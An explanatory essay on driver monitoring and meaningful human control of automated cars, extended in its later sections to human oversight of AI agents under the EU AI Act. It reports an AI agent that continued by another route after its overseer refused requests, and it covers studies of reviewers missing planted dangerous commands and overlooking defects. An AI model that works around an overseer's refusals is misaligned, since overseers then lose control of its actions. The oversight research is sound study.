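The board can only recommend changes, but NHTSA can order a recall. NHTSA opened its own investigation of BlueCruise in April 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in January 2025. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025) records four frontal collisions, two of them fatal, that the agency knew of by June 2025. ArcaMax reported that the investigation was still open after the board published its findings, and NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result since.

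### Whether monitoring reduces crashes

None of these field studies and investigations shows that driver monitoring has reduced crashes. The IIHS trials measured what drivers did with their eyes and hands, and 14 people driving 12,000 miles with Autopilot is far too small a sample to detect a change in crash rates. Crash investigators can learn how monitoring failed, but they don't see the crashes that a timely reminder prevented.

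IIHS says there is no evidence that partial automation makes driving safer. That is a judgement about assisted driving as a whole. Monitoring could still make assisted driving safer, even if monitored assisted driving were no safer than unassisted driving.

American crash reports are a poor basis for judging what monitoring changes. NHTSA requires carmakers to report certain crashes involving assisted driving. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla filed 2,439 of these reports, about 85% of the total, and no other carmaker filed more than 99. NTSB attributes much of this gap to how companies learn about crashes. Tesla learned of most of its reported crashes from data sent by the car, while Ford learned of one of the two BlueCruise crashes from a post on an owners' forum. Differences in the totals therefore reflect the carmakers' data connections more than their monitoring.

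A fair test would compare similar cars with and without a particular kind of monitoring, on the same roads over the same period, and count crashes per kilometre of assisted driving. The Tesla recall, which changed the software in two million cars, might have offered such a comparison. Researchers would need to know how far each car had driven with Autopilot on and when it was updated, and they would need a record of its alerts to the driver. American rules do not require cars to record these alerts, and the board has asked NHTSA to change that.

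## Judging what a passed check shows about human control

If a driver passes every check and her car still crashes, whether she was in control depends on tracking (whether the car responded to the relevant human reasons) and tracing (whether anyone understood both the system and their own responsibility for it). Driver monitoring supports tracking somewhat, but it supports tracing much less.

### From the purpose of a journey to a turn of the wheel

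A car may move to the right because its driver wants to leave the motorway, get home or have an early night before work, and all three explanations can be true at once. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) arranges such reasons on a scale by how closely they influence what the car does. The scale builds on a model by the psychologist John Michon, who divided driving into strategic planning, tactical manoeuvres and operational control. At the end furthest from the car's movements, it adds the norms and values of a society, since a speed limit also helps to explain how a car moves.

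The last column of the table applies the scale to driver monitoring.

| Distance from the car's movement | Example of a reason | What monitoring can tell the car |
|---|---|---|
| Furthest: norms and values | Nobody should endanger other road users | Nothing |
| Far: plans | The driver wants to get home safely | Whether she is in a state to carry out the plan |
| Near: manoeuvres | She wants to overtake a lorry | Very little, though a look in the mirror is a hint |
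| Nearest: operations | She wants to steer left now | Whether a movement of the wheel is likely to be deliberate |

Only the order of the reasons matters. A Mars rover might respond to its operator's steering only after 14 minutes, but the operator's wish to steer around a crater would still be the nearest reason.

Distant reasons are usually more complex, and they can conflict with near ones. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer, as an illustration, a simple rule in which the car responds to the nearest reason that does not conflict with a more distant one. In their example, a woman driving home through thick fog steers straight towards a wreck she cannot see. The car swerves round it because her intention to keep straight conflicts with her plan to get home safely. They stress that other rules are possible, and that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should put first.

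Regulation 157 similarly lets a car suppress steering that would cause an imminent collision, but the driver check contributes nothing to this protection.

### What monitoring adds to tracking

In 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot failed to recognize a lorry crossing its path, and the crash killed the driver. Tesla argued that he had not been supervising the car properly, despite several warnings. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that his intention to leave the steering to the car had come into conflict with his intention to arrive safely, and the car responded only to the first.

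They give two reasons for this. The car could not detect the lorry, and it could not detect that the driver was unable to intervene. If it had detected his condition, it could have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane when he did not react to its warnings. This is the best argument that monitoring contributes to control. A car that detects that its driver will not intervene can protect her more distant interests another way. The stopping manoeuvres in Regulations 157 and 171 now do roughly what the two philosophers wanted.

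But responding to a driver's state is different from responding to her reasons. Suppose two ALKS drivers unbuckle their belts at 100 km/h, one to fetch a magazine from the back seat and the other to help a choking child. Their reasons differ morally, but both cars issue the same transition demand. This response happens to suit the parent fairly well, since she would want the car to stop, but the car would have responded the same way whatever she wanted.

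Two of the rules covered earlier come closer to tracking reasons. Under Regulation 157, the force needed to override the steering depends partly on how attentive the driver is, so the car uses her attentiveness as evidence of whether she meant to turn the wheel. Euro NCAP also takes account of the driver's purpose by treating driving-related glances, such as a look in the mirror, separately from glances at a phone, although both take her eyes off the road.

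Both rules still infer the driver's purpose from an outward sign. Neither can detect whether her intention is sensible, so the car follows the input of an attentive driver who wrongly believes the next lane is free more readily than that of an inattentive driver. A car that gives less weight to an inattentive driver's input also needs to detect quickly when she is attentive again, which the backup system in the Delft simulator often failed to do.

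Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that tracking is a property of the whole system, which includes road signs, laws, designers and drivers as well as the car. They say this in reply to the objection that the standard is too high because no car will understand human reasons in the near future. People can build a reason into a machine that doesn't understand it. On this view, a car that stops for an unconscious driver tracks the reasons of the lawmakers who required it to stop, and almost certainly the driver's reasons too. But her passed check is not evidence that the car is responding to what she wants at that moment.

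Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that more automation can increase meaningful human control if it responds better to the relevant reasons. On this view, a conditionally automated system such as an ALKS satisfies tracking on a stretch of motorway if it handles every situation there as its passengers, other road users and lawmakers would want, even while the driver reads. Whether she passes her availability check then matters mainly for what happens when the system reaches its limits.

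### The evaluation cascade

Tracing concerns people's abilities and knowledge, which are hard to measure. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, present a method for estimating them, the "evaluation cascade". An assessor gives each person involved with the system a score on a six-point scale, with 5 as the highest score, for four aspects:

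- A: how far anyone exerts operational control of the vehicle
- B: how far a human is involved
- C: how well that human understands the system and can use it
- D: how well they understand their moral responsibility for it

For each aspect, the assessor takes the highest score that anyone achieves. The scores then cascade, so each running score is the lower of the new score and the previous running score. One weak aspect therefore limits every running score after it, and the running score at D is the final result.

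Santoni de Sio and colleagues report a worked case of a car that either a human or the automation can drive. It scored 5 for operational control and 4 for human involvement, but only 2 for understanding and 2 for responsibility, so it got 2 out of 5 for tracing. It was easy to establish who was operating the car, but people's understanding of the system and their own role was weak.

The method also applies to a driver who passes every check. Suppose a commuter has an ALKS that works up to 60 km/h. She believes that if she ignores a transition demand, the car will pull over to the hard shoulder and stop there. In fact it will stop in its own lane, as Regulation 157 allows. One morning the car issues a demand while she is writing a message, and she decides to finish it. She is belted, awake, blinking and moving, so she counts as available throughout. The car stops in the middle lane and a van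 runs into it.

The scores below are hypothetical. They assume that she accepts in general that she must answer for the driving when the car needs her.

| Aspect | Her score | Running score | What monitoring shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: operational control | 4 | 4 | She is in the seat, and the car can detect her hands on the wheel if she takes it |
| B: human involvement | 4 | 4 | She is awake and available |
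| C: understanding and use of the system | 1 | 1 | Nothing about what she believes |
| D: understanding of responsibility | 4 | 1 | Nothing |

Monitoring provides evidence for the first two rows but none for the other two, and better sensors would not change that. Even if they justified a 5 for both A and B, her final score would still be 1. If the car detected that she was asleep, B might fall to 0, and the final score would fall to 0 as well. The cascade therefore has the same asymmetry as the crash experiments, where a failed check was stronger evidence than a pass.

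The method can combine one person's score for C with another person's score for D, which is a weakness that matters for carmakers. Suppose the assessor also scores an engineer who knows exactly where the car will stop (5 for C) but thinks the driver is responsible for whatever follows an ignored demand (1 for D). The highest score for C is now the engineer's 5, and the highest for D is the driver's 4. The running scores become 4, 4, 4 and 4, so the car gets 4 out of 5.

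But tracing requires at least one person with both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, and nobody in this example has both. Taking the lower of C and D for each person first would give 1 for the driver and 1 for the engineer, which describes the case better. An assessor who uses the cascade should therefore look at the individual scores before relying on the total.

The scores are also subjective, and two assessors could easily disagree about whether a driver deserves a 2 or a 3 for understanding. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe the table as a compressed version that its users can expand and refine. The table is more useful for showing where knowledge is missing than for ranking cars.

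### What Tesla drivers know and what they do

The commuter's misunderstanding is invented, but researchers at Delft have interviewed real drivers. In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) analysed 99 of 103 interviews with people who used Tesla's Autopilot and the test version of Full Self-Driving. They looked for evidence that drivers knew the rules, could take corrective action and accepted responsibility.

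Most of the themes they found under the first two headings concerned variation in behaviour.

| Topic | Theme | Drivers who mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel | Both hands | 39 |
| Hands on the wheel | One hand | 13 |
| Hands on the wheel | Depends on which system is on | 16 |
| Staying alert | Awareness of the surroundings | 17 |
| Staying alert | Varies on motorways | 7 |
| Staying alert | Depends on which system is on | 26 |
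| Readiness to act | Control of the steering wheel | 19 |
| Readiness to act | Control of the pedals | 10 |
| Readiness to act | Depends on which system is on | 28 |
| Responsibility | Agrees that the driver must keep control and responsibility | 19 |

These numbers count mentions, so they do not show that only 39 of the 99 drivers kept both hands on the wheel. Drivers generally knew the requirements and accepted that a crash would be their fault, but several were less alert and less ready to act with Autopilot on a motorway than with Full Self-Driving in a city. One said he kept a hand on the wheel "just enough to satisfy the torquing requirement".

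In terms of the cascade, these drivers might score well for responsibility and still be poorly prepared to exercise it, because feeling responsible does not keep a person alert on an uneventful road. Some drivers reported the opposite effect, saying that the system freed them to watch the mirrors and look further ahead. Monitoring could help distinguish the two groups if it measured where drivers looked over a long period, rather than only detecting a hand on the wheel.

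The interviews have limits. Suryana and colleagues recruited participants through online Tesla groups, and Tesla had admitted people to the test programme partly based on their safety scores. Participants described their own behaviour, and the questions were not designed to measure meaningful human control. The researchers also kept only themes that at least five drivers mentioned, so the results could have left out the views of a few drivers who rejected responsibility.

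In the doctoral thesis that includes this study, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) concludes that Tesla's systems do not fully satisfy the requirements of meaningful human control. On tracking, drivers complained that the systems braked for obstacles that did not exist and missed debris. On tracing, drivers followed the rules selectively, and some put a weight on the wheel.

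The thesis recommends stricter reminders to hold the wheel on motorways, where drivers relax, and fewer in cities, where they are already alert. By contrast, Euro NCAP's grading requires earlier distraction warnings in at least one critical setting, such as complex traffic. The thesis focuses on where a lapse is most likely, and Euro NCAP on where it would do the most harm. A manufacturer could reasonably do both, because the reminders concern the driver's hands and the warnings concern the driver's eyes.

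### Whether behaviour reveals who is in control

If drivers' own accounts are unreliable, a car might get better information from how they drive. Suryana and other researchers tested this in a simulator with 24 drivers. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and steered a car at a fixed 50 km/h along a rural road, overtaking slower traffic. In every automated drive, the system "failed to detect" one motorcyclist and steered towards a collision without warning.

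The drivers tried two ways of sharing control. In one, they and the automation could apply force to the wheel at the same time. In the other, the automation switched off for a second whenever the driver pushed hard enough. After each drive, participants rated from 1 to 10 how much control they had felt, how well they and the car had understood each other, and how responsible they had felt. The researchers compared these ratings with measurements such as reaction time, steering force and the smoothness of the car's path.

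Only one predicted relationship held up, which was that drivers who had to fight the wheel more gave lower ratings for how well the car had understood them. No measurement reliably predicted how responsible drivers felt, and their sense of responsibility did not differ measurably between the two ways of sharing control. The thesis concludes that behavioural measurements can capture aspects of tracking, but that tracing "cannot be inferred from behaviour alone".

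Contrary to the researchers' expectations, drivers who intervened later reported more control. This may be a coincidence, because it came from an exploratory analysis that tested many combinations. If the effect is real, judging control by asking drivers could be misleading, because a driver could feel most in control when she had left the least time to avoid the motorcyclist.

With 24 participants aged 23 to 36, the experiment could easily miss a moderate relationship, so it cannot show that no useful measurement exists. It also measured steering and the car's motion, so it did not test whether gaze would do better. The conclusion about tracing has stronger support than these statistics, because two drivers can press the same switch at the same moment even if only one of them knows what the car will do next.

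### What the data recorder can settle

Investigators cannot test the driver's state before a crash after it has happened, so they depend on what the car has stored. Regulation 157 requires an ALKS car to carry a Data Storage System for Automated Driving, which records a short list of events. Each entry contains the type of event, the reason for it where relevant, the date and the time to the second. The car must also make it possible to identify the software version that was running.

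| Recorded event | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The system switches on or off | Whether the system or the human was driving | Whether she understood the traffic when she took over |
| Transition demand, with its cause | Whether the car asked for help, when and why | Whether she noticed and understood the demand |
| Driver's input reduced or suppressed | That the car resisted what she was doing | What she was trying to do |
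| Minimum risk manoeuvre begins | That the car started to bring itself to a stop | Why she had not responded |
| Detected collision | When the impact happened in relation to the other events | Whether an attentive driver could have avoided it |

The recorder works well for its intended purpose, which is to show whether the driver or the system was driving. Without it, a driver could blame the system for a crash she caused after taking over, and a manufacturer could claim she had been driving when she had not. If two events fall within the same second, the entries must still show which came first.

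The recorder stores much less about the driver's condition. It logs a failed availability check, an empty seat or an unfastened belt as the cause of a transition demand, but it logs nothing when the driver passes a check. Regulation 157 does not require it to store where the driver looked or which two signs the car accepted as evidence that she was available. The American investigators of the BlueCruise crashes could reconstruct the drivers' glances because they had data of that kind.

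In the commuter's case, the required entries would show a transition demand, then the start of a minimum risk manoeuvre, then a collision. They would look the same if she had suffered a stroke just after the demand began and been unable to move her hands. She could be blamed for choosing to finish a message, but not for having a stroke. Medical evidence or the phone's records might distinguish the two cases.

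A manufacturer may store more than the regulation requires. Recording every glance would help investigators, but it would create a detailed record of what people do in their own cars. A reasonable compromise would be to keep only the monitoring results from the short period before each transition demand or collision, including any uncertain results.

### Continuous assessment as part of control

People disagree about how much to rely on these checks. The most favourable view is that assessing the driver is part of meaningful human control. *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (2025) reports a workshop where 11 experts from research, industry and government discussed what was missing for such control on the road. They widely agreed that a single driving test is not enough, and proposed "continuous driver assessment".

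They meant repeated checks of skill and knowledge rather than a camera in the car. Drivers might take regular refresher modules, as members of some professions do, or train in a simulator as airline pilots do. The assessment could change whenever a software update changed what the car does.

The case for repeated assessment is strong because it covers the rows of the cascade that monitoring leaves blank. A driver may have passed her test 30 years before she first used an ALKS, and the system may change overnight. The commuter could have learned in five minutes where her car would stop. Assessment would also complement monitoring, since the camera checks every few seconds whether the driver is awake, and the assessment would check every year or two whether she knows what to do.

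However, training may achieve only so much. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report a discussion with 11 Dutch driving examiners, who complained that nobody takes responsibility for making sure drivers understand their cars' assistance systems. But some questioned whether people can learn to supervise automation at all, and the group urged designers not to make monitoring the car a key task for the driver. They thought monitoring takes extensive training and personal qualities that not everyone has. Training also made no measurable difference to response times in the American experiment described earlier.

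*A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* calls it unrealistic to expect drivers at Level 3 to remain vigilant and take over at any time. That criticism fits assisted driving better than an ALKS, whose driver does not have to watch the road. Where it applies, assessing drivers more often would mostly show that they cannot stay vigilant. Training is therefore a good remedy for the commuter, who lacked a fact, but would do little for a supervisor who knows all the facts and stops paying attention after half an hour.

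### A check on preconditions

A more sceptical view is that monitoring verifies only the preconditions for human control. The Swedish track experiments support this view, since many drivers who were watching the road still crashed into the object ahead.

This view is right about the driver but can understate the value of the car's response. A monitoring system that detects only one condition can still be useful because of the response it triggers. If the system detects that a driver has collapsed and the car stops safely, the people who designed and required that response have exercised control over what happened, even though the driver could not.

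The value of a verified precondition therefore depends on what the car does when the driver fails the check. If the car can bring itself to a safe stop, the check protects people even if it does not measure the driver's judgement. The check may do little for a driver who cannot respond if the car only sounds an alarm and switches off the steering assistance, as the old hands-on-wheel rule allowed. An assessor should give credit for the car's response as well as for the check, but should not describe either as proof that the driver was in control.

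### The moral crumple zone

The harshest criticism of monitoring is that it helps shift blame onto a person with little real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and in a moral crumple zone the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation. Santoni de Sio and colleagues apply the idea to drivers who take the blame, and possibly the legal liability, for something they could not control.

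Driver monitoring could make this worse. The manufacturer chooses the signs of readiness, decides how to measure them and often holds the data. It can say that a driver ignored her duty if the system classed her as inattentive, or that she had every chance to intervene if it classed her as attentive. Yet watching the road does not guarantee a timely response. One of the Tesla drivers in the interviews expected to "lose in court" if he blamed Autopilot.

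The recorder contributes to the same problem. For the driver who was messaging before she took the wheel and hit the motorcyclist, it would show a takeover demand, a prompt response and a collision a few seconds later. The record would show her as in charge at impact but contain nothing about the twenty minutes in which the system had let her ignore the traffic.

But the same data can protect a driver. They are powerful evidence in her favour if they show that the car never issued a transition demand, or that she responded within two seconds to one that came too late. Without a record, a court might assume that the person in the driver's seat was at fault. Switching off the monitoring would not remove the moral crumple zone and might leave her with less evidence to defend herself with.

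Monitoring becomes unfair when someone infers from a driver's passed check that she could have prevented the crash. An investigator can avoid this mistake by asking what a typical driver could have done with the same warning and the same time. If three in ten attentive drivers would have crashed too, that points towards a problem with the system's design, whatever the camera recorded about this driver. She may still bear some blame, for instance if she had ignored repeated reminders.

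### The ready driver in German and British law

How much of this affects the driver depends on the law. Germany and Britain both let drivers look away while an approved system is driving, but their laws allow it in different ways.

Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, the person who activates a conditionally automated system is the driver, even while the system steers. She may turn her attention away from the traffic, but she must remain ready to notice anything that requires her to act. She must take over without delay if the system prompts her to, or if she recognizes, or should recognize from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using it no longer exist.

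Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a new legal role, the "user-in-charge". While an authorized car is driving itself, this person is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives, but not for other offences, such as being unfit to drive. The company behind the system is responsible for how the car drives and must answer to the regulator. The government planned to have the Act fully in operation in the second half of 2027.

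| Situation | Germany | Britain under the 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|
| The system is driving normally | She is still the driver but may look away | She is the user-in-charge and is immune from prosecution for how the car drives |
| Something is obviously wrong, but the car issues no demand | She must take over if the circumstances should make her realize it | She has no general duty to watch for problems |
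| The car issues a transition demand | She must take over without delay | She must take over before the transition period ends |
| She does not respond | She has breached her duty | Her immunity ends with the transition period |

A passed check does not settle the driver's legal position in either country. The commuter met Regulation 157's standard for availability when she chose to finish her message. A German court would ask why she had not taken over without delay, and proof that she was awake would hurt her case. In Britain, she would have lost her immunity once the transition period ended. A driver who had suffered a stroke would be in a much better position in both countries, so it matters that the recorder might not distinguish the two drivers.

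The countries differ most when the car fails to ask the driver to take over. Suppose an ALKS drives towards a serious crash scene, with flashing lights and people on the road, and issues no demand. A German driver who was reading might have to explain why she did not notice. Passing the availability check would help her little, because blinking and moving do not show what she could see or hear while reading. In Britain the main question would be whether the car was driving itself at the time, which the recorder can show.

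The British approach thus requires less of driver monitoring. It ties the driver's protection to the mode the car was in, which the car can record reliably, whereas German law also relies on a judgement about what she ought to have noticed. The German rule gives her a reason to act when she happens to see a danger that the car has missed, but it leaves her unable to know in advance exactly how far she may withdraw her attention.

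Compensation for the victims depends less on the driver's readiness. In Germany the registered keeper of the car is liable even without fault, and the keeper's insurer normally pays. The driver is also liable unless she shows she was not at fault. In Britain the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay when a listed self-driving car causes a crash while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. A van driver injured in the commuter's crash would not have to wait for anyone to establish the commuter's state of mind.

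None of this protection extends to assisted driving. In both countries, a person who supervises a Level 2 system is the driver and has a driver's ordinary duties. If she stares at a stationary lorry and waits too long for the car to brake, a camera record of her gaze will probably count against her, because it suggests that she saw the lorry and did nothing.

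## Applying the same tests to people who oversee AI systems

Under the EU's AI Act, people will have to supervise AI systems in offices and hospitals much as drivers supervise assisted cars. Article 14 of the Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the amended text, lists five things that a system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

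- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, known as automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set a date of 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and law enforcement. The National Law Review reports that an amendment, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved that date to 2 December 2027. The date for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, is now 2 August 2028. The law firm Freshfields explains that the technical standards that providers need to show compliance would not be ready in time.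 FEDIL, a Luxembourg industry federation, lists human oversight among the postponed duties.

Article 14 has no counterpart to the 30-second window in Regulation 157. It requires a system to make oversight possible, but does not require anyone to check whether an overseer is doing the job at a given moment. Its closest equivalent to a countable test applies to remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for law enforcement and border control. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is "effective", or when an overseer has recognized her own automation bias.

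### Four conditions for an effective overseer

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) offers the clearest standard. It argues that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. The table also shows how the paper relates them to Article 14.

| Condition | Meaning | An overseer who falls short | Related duty in Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
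| Causal power | She can change what the system does, or its effects | Her stop button does not work | Override, stop |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it | She cannot tell which files a command will delete | Understand, interpret, resist automation bias |
| Self-control | She can choose an action, carry it out and keep her attention on the task | Her mind wanders during a dull shift | Override, stop, resist automation bias |
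| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk | She mainly wants to clear her queue | Little direct equivalent |

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions make a person morally responsible. All four must hold for the same person, so an engineer's knowledge cannot make up for an overseer's ignorance, although it could in the evaluation cascade for cars. The conditions come in degrees, and the paper leaves open how much of each is enough.

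One of its examples is a person who oversees a fleet of driverless vehicles. If the job is so uneventful that a normal person cannot help daydreaming, the oversight is ineffective even if the stop button works, and the fault lies in the job rather than the person. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the same four conditions to the design of such jobs and recommends giving overseers stimulating tasks and real autonomy.

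An overseer's causal power can also be weaker than a log of their refusals would suggest. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes an interviewee who refused several requests from an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself. The agent then continued another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still within the boundary those refusals had set.

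### Signs a computer can record

Because reviewers already work on a computer, an employer who wants to check oversight in real time can easily record several signs roughly like those that driver monitoring systems use.

| Sign | What it stands in for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer is logged in | Presence | Whether she is at her desk |
| She clicks to approve a request | Availability | Whether she read it |
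| She spends a certain time on each item | Attentiveness | Whether she was reading or making coffee |
| She overrides a certain share of items | Attentiveness, over many items | Whether she overrode the right ones |

The override rate means little unless the employer knows how often the system is wrong, even though it looks the most like a measure of performance. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 outputs contain an error and a reviewer rejects 30. She may have caught every error, or she may have picked 30 outputs at random and caught about one. Her override rate would be 3% in both cases.

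### Whether the signs predict caught errors

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, compared several signs with what reviewers caught. They had 36 programmers each complete six short tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks but broke one of the requirements. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

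Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

| Sign | Defect fixed | Defect missed |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the task | 10.8 min | 5.8 min |
| Share of time without typing | 62% | 43% |
| Own rating of thoroughness, out of 5 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Own rating of confidence, out of 5 | 4.2 to 4.3 | 3.9 to 4.1 |
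| Gaze | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Heart rate and breathing | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

Time on the task separated the two groups best, but a programmer who finds a defect also needs time to fix it. Some of the extra five minutes may therefore be a result of catching the error rather than the reason for it. Time would also be a much less useful sign if an employer set a minimum, because a reviewer could wait until it had passed.

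The finding about typing is a reason not to treat activity as attention. Programmers who fixed the defect spent more time with their hands still, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that counted keystrokes as a sign of engagement, much as Regulation 157 counts blinks and movements, would have rated them as less engaged.

Gaze was no better as a measure. Over all the tasks, people who fixed the defect shifted their gaze less often than people who missed it. But when Dissanayake and colleagues looked at the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, one of the differences in gaze reversed and others disappeared. These people were looking at code whether they fixed the defect or missed it, and their eye movements did not show whether they were comparing the code with the requirements.

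Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in tasks that came right after one in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that a visible failure makes people careful only briefly.

A better display may not help much either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies in which people reviewed records of an agent's steps. Participants missed small errors with large effects when the display listed the steps. A new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. The speed of a response is a poor substitute for its quality here, as it is when drivers take over from automation.

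### What approval figures show

Many AI agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of these requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that nobody is reading them. Users do reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes, though many may just prefer a different plan. Users can also still be paying attention when they let the agent act without asking. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often.

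Anthropic therefore tested this more directly by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replacing the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. All the testers were present and available, and all answered the request, but only 143 (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

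The company published these results to justify replacing most requests with an automatic check, which blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers were also working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, and owners might guard their own files more carefully. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and many real errors are harder to recognize.

The figures also show that a tired human adds little to an automatic check. The check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused six of them, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who saw only a few doubtful cases a day might add more, but the study did not test that.

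Approval can also fail because the request contains too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of those 80, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains, so a user can read the whole request and still lack epistemic access.

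### How strong automation bias is

Experiments on automation bias help explain these approvals, though the strength of the bias varies widely. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, describes a strict way to measure it by counting cases in which a person first judges correctly and then gives in to a wrong output from the system. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a similar experiment to compare participants from the US Military Academy with the general public. After making their own identification and then seeing a suggestion, participants switched to a wrong suggestion in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other.

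A person who approves an agent's command usually hasn't formed her own judgement first. Sterz and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the system's output only after they have made up their minds, which may make a wrong answer less likely to sway them. This would work for a doctor reading a scan, but nobody could do it for hundreds of commands a day.

The effort required to disagree with an AI system also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort, or if they viewed AI more favourably. If approval takes one click and refusal requires a written explanation, an employer should expect too few refusals.

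Other studies found weaker effects. Of the experiments covered by the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and knew little about it. The four that found no bias all used experts on tasks from their own work. Three of the nine also used such experts, but found much weaker evidence of bias. These results are a good reason not to apply the 13.6% figure to every profession. But expertise does not remove the problem. In the programming study, people who rated themselves as advanced fixed only 57% of the silent defects, compared with 17% for beginners.

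### What carries over from cars

If a driver does not respond, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre. An AI system can have a similar default, and should treat an unanswered request as refused. Anthropic applies a version of this to its coding agent. After an automatic check blocks the agent three times in a row or 20 times in a session, the agent must stop and ask a human. If it is running where it cannot ask anyone, the process ends.

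An AI agent can usually hold an email or a payment until a person has read it, whereas a car at 130 km/h cannot wait while someone considers a lane change. The agent's reviewer therefore does not have to react within seconds, and a slow answer does harm only if the task is urgent.

Cars can also adapt to an inattentive driver, for instance by braking earlier. An AI system could have less freedom when its reviewer's attention lapses. It might continue with changes that are easy to undo, such as edits to files with a saved history, but hold back deletions, payments and messages to outsiders. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes a related idea from the debate on autonomous weapons, "boxed autonomy", in which a human keeps the system within set limits. An employer could tighten those limits after a reviewer has handled fifty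 requests in a session.

Some designs might do the opposite and give an agent more freedom as its reviewer tires. An "adaptive" permission system uses a person's past decisions to predict or adjust what the agent may do next, but *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

Asking users for approval more often is not a good way to keep them in control of an AI system. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that commercial agents' reliance on user approval creates a high risk of fatigue, which makes people more likely to ignore warnings or grant too much permission. Each unnecessary request adds to this fatigue, as a false alarm does in a car.

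### What does not carry over

Many AI tasks have no safe stop. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that an agent's wrong actions can be costly or irreversible. Stopping an agent does not bring back an email it has sent. If someone stops an agent halfway through moving patient records between two hospital systems, doctors may find some records in neither. Article 14 requires a stop that leads to a safe state, so for such tasks the provider has to make that state possible in advance, for instance by keeping the old records until staff have checked the new ones.

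A driver also supervises only one car, while one person may oversee many agents. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer who usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to. Suppose each agent needs a decision every two minutes and a careful decision takes 40 seconds. Three agents would take up all of a reviewer's time. With a fourth, she would have 160 seconds of work every 120 seconds, so she would have to hurry or fall behind. Her log could record constant activity without showing which agent she had neglected.

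Reviewers' workload is hard to predict from a system's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At 1,000 cases a day, the difference is 96 reviews. The paper also cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied primarily on human evaluation, so a shortage of reviewers' time would affect many of them.

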